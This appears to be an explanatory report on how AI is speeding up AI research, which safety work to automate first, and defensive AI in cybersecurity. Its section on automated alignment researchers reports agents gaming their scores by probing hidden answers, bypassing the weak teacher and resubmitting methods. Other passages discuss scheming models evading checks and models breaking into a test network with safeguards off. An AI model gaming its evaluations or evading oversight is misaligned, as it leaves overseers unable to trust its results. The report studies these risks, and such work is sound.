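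Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold, the point at which AI causes two years of progress to happen in one. In August it said it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

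### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the required speedup in labour at 4 to 9 times. She settles on roughly 10 times because ideas also get harder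 to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The same reasoning applies to other estimates of the overall pace. The last column uses Amdahl's law to calculate the smallest share of researchers' work that must have become faster, assuming AI did that share instantly. The ranges depend on whether algorithms used to contribute twice as much growth as compute or the same amount. They leave out Cotra's allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find.

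| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithms | Research labour | Smallest share of work sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times | 52% to 61% |
| 1.4 times (Ord) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times | 61% to 69% |
| 2 times (METR's central estimate) | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times | 84% to 89% |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times | 94% to 96% |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore covers very different situations. At the low end, AI has taken over something like the coding half of the job. In the middle, it has sped up nearly everything researchers do. The middle case is hard to reconcile with the performance of OpenAI's agents, which still complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, although an assistant can speed up work that it can't finish by itself. Squaring the improvement to get the labour speedup also assumes that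 labour accounts for half of progress in algorithms. If it accounted for 70%, an improvement of 2.5 times would need labour to go 3.7 times faster, not 6.3. Cotra's figure of 10 is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but both are very uncertain and may agree by chance.

### Will the remaining human steps hold research back?

*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that faster researchers will soon be waiting for machines. A team can write and debug its experiments in hours instead of days, but running them still requires cluster time, electricity and clean data, and someone has to verify the results. Cotra's model already includes some of this slowdown. Under the table's most demanding assumptions, doubling the speed of labour again, from 9 times to 18, would raise the overall pace only from 2 to 2.6 times.

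Reaching five times the old pace would require labour to go 81 times faster. People could then do at most about 1% of the work at their old speed, compared with 11% now. Much of the work people still do is probably judging which ideas to pursue, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. If AI can't learn to do this, the speedup should level off not far above its present level, however good AI becomes at everything else.

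METR looked for such limits and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would be a serious one over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Naam would object that results from well-specified tasks are weak evidence about messy research, and METR agrees that its index leans towards tasks that are easy to check. But METR also lists evidence that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects, so it could be biased in either direction.

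Making many attempts may partly replace judgement. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who describes finding very promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which ones work. This turns a weak-link problem into one where the result depends on the best attempt, as long as a quick test can separate good ideas from bad. It works less well when each test needs a large training run. AI may also help with the compute shortage by finding smaller experiments that answer the same question.

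The human share is shrinking too. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's figures show Claude doing almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. If AI could eventually do whole projects without waiting for anyone, the limit that human work places on the overall speed-up under Amdahl's law would disappear. If the speed-up kept compounding, Rodriguez writes, two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three. Each step requires AI to take over nearly all of whatever still slows the work down, and nobody has yet shown that it can do so for research judgement.

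Current evidence suggests that research will keep accelerating over the next year, because AI can still take over many ordinary research tasks. It does not show whether AI will quickly take over the last few percent of tasks too. A continued fall in the share of project time that depends on people would be better evidence of that than further gains in AI's coding speed.

Some human steps are slow on purpose. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model and two months to check that it is safe. If AI makes building five times faster, it takes 1.2 months, and checking takes up almost two-thirds of the schedule. Skipping the checks would then save more time than reducing the building time to zero. Faster AI research therefore increases the temptation to remove safety checks, unless AI can speed them up without making them worse.

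### What holds back a harmful project?

The same arithmetic applies to a group trying to cause serious harm. Such a project typically needs knowledge, a plan, resources, practical skill and a way to avoid getting caught. AI may help a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five steps and all of them must succeed.

| Situation | Four easier steps | Hardest step | Whole project |
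|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% each | 2% | About 1 in 800 |
| AI helps with the easier steps | 90% each | 2% | About 1 in 76 |
| The hardest step becomes manageable | 90% each | 50% | About 1 in 3 |

AI's help with the easier steps makes success ten times as likely and makes the hardest step far more important as a barrier. Without that help, making the hardest step manageable would raise the chance of success only to about 3%. An observer might still conclude that the models are fairly harmless, because success remains unlikely while the hardest step is difficult. But even in the second row, a group that could make 50 independent attempts cheaply and without getting caught would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are more realistic for a computer intrusion than for a project that needs scarce materials, where one failure may end it.

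The missing ability will differ between kinds of project. As with its other weak spots, AI may lack a digital ability for no more than about two years, and a physical one for longer. The barrier could also fall if the group recruits someone who has the skill, pays someone else to do that step, or finds a plan that avoids it. If each of these three routes, and AI learning the skill, had an independent 10% chance of opening in any year, the barrier would have only a 43% chance of lasting two years. A forecast of when AI will acquire the ability is therefore closer to the latest date the protection could end than to the most likely one.

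The kind of missing information in Gans's model also limits estimates like these. Defenders may not know which step is stopping an attacker, especially if most failed projects never come to light. An evaluation that averages a model's help across all the steps would miss the change from the second row to the third. Evaluators need to identify the step where people still fail even with every other advantage, and test whether a new model helps with it.

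## Choosing which safety research to automate first

AI could speed up the research that makes models more capable years before it speeds up the research that makes them safe. The researcher Jan Wehner describes two possible scenarios. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't greatly speed up alignment research until 2032, because alignment research depends on new ideas and has few clear signs of success. In the other, AI speeds up safety research in 2030, but capabilities research doesn't speed up until 2032 because it needs more computing power.

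The order in which safety and capabilities research are automated can matter more than the date. Suppose that, without automation, dangerous AI is 20 years away and the safety research needed to handle it would take 16 years. Suppose also that automation makes each kind of research ten times faster.

| When the speed-ups come | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety research done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in year 4, safety in year 6 | Year 5.6 | 5.6 of the 16 years |
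| Both five years later, in the same order | Year 10.1 | 10.1 of the 16 years |
| Safety in year 4, capabilities in year 6 | Year 7.4 | All of it, by year 5.2 |

Delaying everything by five years still leaves safety research almost six years short, while swapping the order lets it finish with two years to spare. A delay would have to last almost twelve years to have the same effect. These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that the two kinds of research are separate. In practice, some safety work can't start until there are advanced models to study.

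### Wehner's ranking

To forecast the order, Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that should make an area easier to speed up with AI. The ratings combine Wehner's judgement with that of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each area's score is a weighted average of its ratings.

| Research area | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
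| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (safeguards that work even if the model resists them) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) | Safety | 5.53 |
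| Better algorithms for the main training run | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities areas average 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. Splitting that gap of 1.24 points by factor shows where it comes from.

| Factor (a high rating favours automation) | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the gap |
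|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

Without the feedback factor, the two groups would be almost level. The main advantage of safety research is that it needs less computing power, so it should gain more from extra AI labour. The computing power factor would need more than twice its present weight to put safety ahead. METR found that computing power for experiments is unlikely to hold Anthropic back much over the next year, which suggests that this weight should be lowered.

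Wehner spent about a week on the analysis and is quite uncertain about the ratings and the weights. The scores also aren't in units of time, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean a month or several years. A general advance in AI might speed up all ten areas almost at once, and then the ranking would matter little.

One commenter objected that the AIs doing the research may not be scheming (secretly working against their developers), in which case safety research might keep up. Wehner replied that leaving out scheming doesn't change the conclusion, and by the figures above it only narrows the gap to 0.94.

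The same commenter's more serious point was that capabilities researchers will have to wait longer for feedback. Once models can do most week-long tasks, these researchers will need even longer tasks to tell whether a new model is better, whereas safety researchers can often learn something from behaviour that appears within minutes. This point doesn't apply to research on efficiency, which holds capability constant, or to the main training run, where researchers already have a good quick measure.

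Another commenter, Ben West, suggested adding a factor for work where quantity matters more than quality. Thousands of mediocre simulated attacks can help researchers test a safeguard, whereas many mediocre ideas for training models are of little use. Wehner agreed that this factor favours AI control and, on the capabilities side, data generation.

### Work with a check and work without one

Tasks within each area differ greatly, which the feedback scores don't show. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish verifiable ("crisp") tasks from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a model's honesty is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photo contains a bus, but the ones people systematically misjudge are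 dangerous.

Alignment research has many of these because nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and then judge how much that reveals. In interpretability, for instance, an agent can easily check whether a detector finds lies in a labelled set of examples, but that check doesn't show whether the detector would catch a much stronger model with a reason to hide its lies. An agent can also write and run thousands of test scenarios, but someone has to decide which behaviour matters and whether the scenarios would reveal it.

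Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into conceptual research, empirical research and direct work. Empirical research involves running experiments, while direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. He groups the design of measures with conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments usually design the measures too. He argues that empirical alignment research needs nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, so companies will automate it without an extra push. But they are likely to lack good measures for the agents to optimize.

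A high place in Wehner's ranking is therefore a reason to hand an area to agents early, but not necessarily to spend scarce effort on automating it. That effort is worth more in areas where it would change how soon agents can do the work.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The first major result of 2026 came in April, from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

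PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Giving each copy a different, loosely described starting direction helped a lot, because otherwise they converged on a few similar ideas.

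The methods worked less well elsewhere. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and saw a gain of half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their set-up was partly to blame, but also found that agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

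The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. They also found they could work out the hidden correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Its score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored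 zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures, taking up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores, the top scorer would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. Luck can't easily explain the improvement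 on all ten unseen benchmarks, but it may have inflated the agents' lead over people.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create benchmarks, found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because people had already chosen the benchmarks in the first experiment. Human ideas may matter more for choosing what to measure than for improving results on an existing benchmark.

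A smaller trial came closer to how a company might use automated researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, so the two models could differ greatly in other respects.

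Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the methods they report came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

These experiments are strong evidence that AI can do useful alignment research once someone has defined a way to score the results. Chen and colleagues expect such research to get harder, because more serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and each test would take days too. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities. Wehner's commenter expected long tasks to slow capabilities research instead. Who is right depends largely on whether safety researchers can find short tests that predict how a model behaves over a long job.

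### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Automated research could go badly wrong even if no AI is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Suppose people produce 100 results, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, leaving four. If agents make only ten errors in 100 results but reviewers catch just 20% of them, eight remain. The finished research would then contain twice as many mistakes, even though the agents made half as many.

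People may not think to look for some of the errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more work than anyone has time to review carefully.

Correct results can mislead too if researchers combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the initial estimate of the probability of scheming is 50% and each paper alone would halve the odds, ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%, but ten that repeat the same evidence would lower it only to 33%. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, so a large body of automated research may contain much less evidence than it appears to.

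Researchers in most sciences eventually correct such mistakes through further experiments, but alignment researchers might discover them only after a dangerous model has been released.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for this work, and neither is ready. Developers can train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has unless they can judge the harder work. Or they can split a hard question into parts for people to judge, but some parts will still need difficult judgements, and nobody has a good method for combining uncertain, overlapping answers.

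### Improving conceptual reasoning before a handover

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what should happen before a company lets AI do nearly all the work of building and aligning its successors. The AI would need good judgement as well as engineering skill, because it would have to answer questions whose answers nobody can check quickly, such as which risks to prioritise. But a more capable model is also harder to test for scheming, so Redwood recommends handing over to a model only slightly more capable than the job requires.

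Jaggedness makes this difficult because, if conceptual reasoning lags, the first model that reasons well enough will be far stronger in other ways. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the *AI 2040* roadmap recommends that a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months pause at roughly this minimum level and spend most of the lead on safety. If models are especially bad at conceptual research, AI may already be speeding up AI development enormously by then. The proposal is to improve conceptual reasoning separately so that a weaker, safer model is good enough.

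Companies may not do this unprompted. Redwood Research expects them to make models follow instructions well on short, checkable tasks, because customers notice failures there, but it sees less commercial pressure to improve models' work on long projects that are very hard to check. Redwood's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, though this is one researcher's impression of models from early 2026. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests that better training data, benchmarks and supporting software could bring useful AI strategic reasoning forward by three to six months.

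The proposal could backfire. A model that reasons better about its situation may also be better at deceiving its developers. The safety benefit comes from handing the work over to a weaker model, so it disappears if the company keeps training until a fixed date. Public benchmarks could also help a reckless competitor improve its models' research judgement. The case is therefore strongest for a company that has already committed to stopping at a certain level of capability, and much weaker for outsiders publishing tools that anyone can use.

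Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes alignment theory as unlikely to succeed in the short term. It instead recommends building half a dozen or more largely independent ways to catch misalignment, and retraining the model whenever one of them raises an alarm. AI systems with roughly human-level research ability could then work on the harder problems. This approach needs less conceptual progress at first, but repeated retraining may select for a model that evades the checks. Someone also has to judge whether the checks are independent, which is the same hard-to-verify question that Bowkis and colleagues raise.

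### Four ways to respond

| Response | Forecast it depends on | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Make safety problems easier to check | Agents will soon be able to improve most scores, and scores can capture the failures that matter | Scores rise, but results on hidden tests and in real use don't |
| Build data and tools now | Agents will be held back by missing records and infrastructure more than by lack of ability | The next model does as well without them, or capabilities teams benefit more |
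| Reserve computing power or early access for safety teams | Safety teams will have more work ready than they can run | Reserved machines sit idle, or results pile up waiting for review |
| Put people on the parts AI will reach last | Judgement will lag well behind experimental work | Agents match experts on this work in blind tests |

*Making problems easier to check* addresses the largest part of Wehner's gap. Wehner suggests creating models with known flaws for researchers to study and setting up simulated contests between attackers and safeguards. Researchers should build several measures for each problem and hide at least one from the agents, since Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark didn't generalise. Easier checking can't cover failures that nobody has thought of.

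*Building data and tools* could mean publishing failed experiments, or setting up research pipelines that can accept each new model. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared literature review from their sycophancy experiment, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run. But Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. So research records will probably stay useful longer than detailed procedures designed for today's models.

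*Reserving resources* is mostly up to the AI companies. Wehner suggests using each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a month's head start lengthens them by only about 21%, so a permanent share of computing power may matter more. Agents also turn computing power into labour, and those in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Reserved computing power would help most in Wehner's second world, where a shortage of it limits capabilities research, because reserving it for safety would leave less for capabilities teams.

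*Moving people to the last parts* means having them choose measures, look for unknown failures and decide what to conclude from a body of evidence. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time on experiments and 40% on such judgement. If agents cut the time people spend on experiments to a tenth of what it was, judgement will take up 87% of the human work on each project. If people on the team still spend most of their week running experiments, the team has probably not adjusted to the automation.

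The forecast behind this last response could be wrong, since Coey may be right that scientific judgement won't be the last ability AI acquires. A planner can test the forecast every few months by repeating the shadow evaluations with new models and having outside experts compare the results blind with the original papers. If agents do as well as people, the team can hand over more of the work. The earlier human work would still provide examples for training and testing the agents.

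Planners who expect capabilities research to speed up first would probably do best to make problems easier to check and move people towards work that needs judgement, since each depends on the other. Agents could start with AI control, tests for dangerous capabilities and fixes for well-understood failures. People should keep the final say on what the results mean, and alignment theory should be among the last areas they hand over.

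## Choosing which defensive and beneficial tools to build early

AI could also reduce risk outside safety research, for instance by fixing insecure software, screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences or helping governments foresee crises. These tools help most if they are ready before the dangers they address, and building them sooner is a large part of what people mean by differential AI development.

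The idea is older than today's AI. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which focuses on building technologies that make defence easier than attack.

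### The case for particular tools

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, applies this thinking to AI. It recommends speeding up helpful tools over delaying harmful ones, partly because one group can build a tool alone, while a delay usually needs wide agreement. It identifies three kinds of helpful tools.

| Kind of tool | Examples | What could go wrong |
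|---|---|---|
| Judgement and forecasting | Forecasting systems, fact-checkers, help with hard philosophical questions | Nobody may know for years whether the advice was good |
| Coordination | Automated negotiation, monitoring that verifies a treaty without exposing secrets | A small group could use them to gain and keep power |
| Specific risks | Automated alignment research, stronger information security, early detection of new pathogens | Attackers may use the same abilities |

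The warning about coordination tools comes from Forethought itself, which adds that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

Builders can get a tool into use sooner in four ways. They can collect the data it needs, such as records of past mistakes, and write tests that show whether it works. They can build software around an existing model or train the model further for the job. They can persuade AI companies and governments to set aside computing power for it, which matters more as AI does more of the development. Or they can remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or an institution that isn't ready to adopt the tool. The right choice depends on what is holding the tool back. If a forecasting system works well but no minister consults it, more training data won't help.

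Forethought expects that obviously profitable tools could be built only weeks or a few months sooner, because companies are already racing to build them. Tools with weaker incentives, or ones that few people have thought of, could be built many months or even years sooner. These figures are judgements, and the essay gives no measured example of a speed-up that large.

Much of this work may not last, since software built around one model is often useless for the next. Forethought accepts this, but thinks a short-lived boost can still be worthwhile if it comes during a critical period or produces data that later tools can use. Jaggedness strengthens the case for acting now, as Toner argues, because a defensive use that nobody works on could still be weak when better models arrive.

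Her argument applies more strongly to some tools than to others. AI is already very good at attacking computers, where success is easy to check, whereas the quality of a proposed treaty may take years to judge. Tools for judgement and coordination would therefore gain more from deliberate effort than another program for finding security holes would, but they are also harder to improve because there is no easy test to train them on. Forecasting tools are probably the most promising of these, because builders can score them on questions that are settled within weeks.

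### When the defence comes first and still arrives late

Suppose forecasters expect a harmful ability in 12 months and the matching defence in 9. If the defence then takes another 9 months to reach everyone who needs it, protection is complete only in month 18, 6 months after the harmful ability arrives. Cutting the roll-out to 4 months would complete protection in month 13 and reduce the gap to 1 month.

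The gap describes only the last system to get protection. If the roll-out takes r months, proceeds evenly and ends g months after the harmful ability arrives, then a share g/r of systems is still exposed on the day it arrives. That share falls steadily to zero over the next g months, so

average unprotected time = g² ÷ 2r

The table applies this to the forecast above and some variations, all of them illustrative.

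| Scenario | Harmful ability | Defence possible | Roll-out | Gap | Average unprotected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | Month 12 | Month 9 | 9 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Faster roll-out | Month 12 | Month 9 | 4 months | 1 month | 4 days |
| Defence possible 3 months sooner | Month 12 | Month 6 | 9 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| AI progresses twice as fast | Month 6 | Month 4.5 | 9 months | 7.5 months | 3 months |
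| AI twice as fast, faster roll-out | Month 6 | Month 4.5 | 4 months | 2.5 months | 3 weeks |

The fourth row is a reason not to simply wait for better AI. Faster progress brings both abilities forward, but it doesn't by itself make hospitals install software sooner, so the gap grows even though the defensive ability still arrives first. A team that expects AI to speed up should put more of its effort into roll-out.

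The averages also understate the risk because they count all systems equally. The last organisations to install a defence are often those with old equipment and few technical staff, and attackers can seek them out.

### What the strongest models can do to a network

This race is furthest along in cybersecurity. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

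The change was quick even for this field. In April, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thinks the newest models could probably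 break into some British organisations unaided.

The same ability could have helped the network's owner. NCSC experts reviewed the design beforehand and, Diario TI reports, found no complete route to the target. A real company with a network like this could have run the model itself for a few hundred dollars, found a route and closed it. AISI staff tried something similar on their own cloud platform, using a range of frontier models for two weeks, and found and fixed several real problems.

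Many defensive tools will also help attackers. System owners can partly offset this by running the tools first, with full access to their systems and permission to change them, but only if they act on the results.

### Finding a flaw before anything depends on it

The best time to find a weakness is before anyone uses the product, because no fix has to be rolled out. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine, and its designers meant it to resist future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover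 a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but keeping the intended security would have meant doubling the size of the keys, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in late July, and the designers withdrew HAWK. No company had to replace anything. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the review process therefore worked as it should. That seems right, although Wetmore's employer, Entrust, sells security products and has an interest in people trusting the new standards. If the flaw had been found five years after adoption, every product using HAWK would have needed an update.

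The attack on HAWK was also unusually easy to confirm, because the researchers could run it and see it work. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident the result was correct. Using AI to review new standards is a strong candidate for early investment, but a budget that doesn't also pay for people to check the model's claims would leave many attacks unconfirmed.

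### Giving defenders a head start

Most important software is already in use, so AI companies have tried giving defenders strong models before releasing them to the public. Anthropic opened Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced around 150 more partners in June. Safeguards on public models had often blocked defenders along with attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests.

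In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, one customer, the security company SpecterOps, says the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve in weeks. This is a testimonial on the seller's own website, but refusals are a plausible bottleneck, and a company can easily remove them for people whose identity it has checked.

A head start is useful until attackers have an equally good model. That happens at the latest when open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects the ability seen on Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027.

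Four months is barely enough time to fix one flaw. By convention, researchers give a software maker up to 90 days before they publish a flaw. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* quotes a Red Hat executive who estimates that the largest US companies then take more than 40 days on average to install a critical fix. If the software maker uses all 90 days, the process takes more than 130 days, or a little over four months, even for a flaw that someone finds and reports on the first day. Many fixes arrive well before the deadline, but many flaws wait weeks for a person to review them.

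The lag may be even shorter than 4 months. Australia's cyber intelligence agency has warned that it is no longer safe to assume attackers trail the frontier by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Researchers had shown that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries.

### Does finding flaws outpace fixing them?

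So far, Anthropic has reported serious flaws in open-source software faster than the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have fixed them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May the company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited the earlier figures below. The later figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) and cover flaws of every severity.

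| | Cited in June | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 | +532 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% | |

The share of fixed flaws doubled while the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is new, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the situation is better than it looks in the table. But Anthropic reported between six and seven flaws for every fix it learned of, and it had found far more than it had reported.

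The quality of the findings is disputed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has checked Anthropic's claims against its public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November he counted 217 fixes in the ledger, against 629 on the dashboard. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 were not security flaws.

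Most of what Anthropic found has never reached a maintainer, so Garrity's most striking figure, that maintainers have fixed less than 1% of everything Anthropic found, is unfair to the project. His criticism of the severity ratings is more damaging, because if half of the reports rated urgent aren't, maintainers lose time they could have spent on the urgent ones.

Companies that own their code have done better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with about 100 a month the year before. These companies have paid staff and don't need anyone else's permission to change their code. AI can both find flaws and write fixes,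 so the difference seems to depend mostly on how many people can check and approve changes.

A fix protects nobody until users install it. An earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw that Linux kernel developers fixed in mid-October, but two major versions of Linux were still vulnerable at the end of the month. Publishing a fix can make things worse for users who haven't installed it, because attackers can study the change to learn what was wrong. The Atlantic Council cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Leaving a flaw unreported isn't safe either, since other people using similar tools keep finding the same ones.

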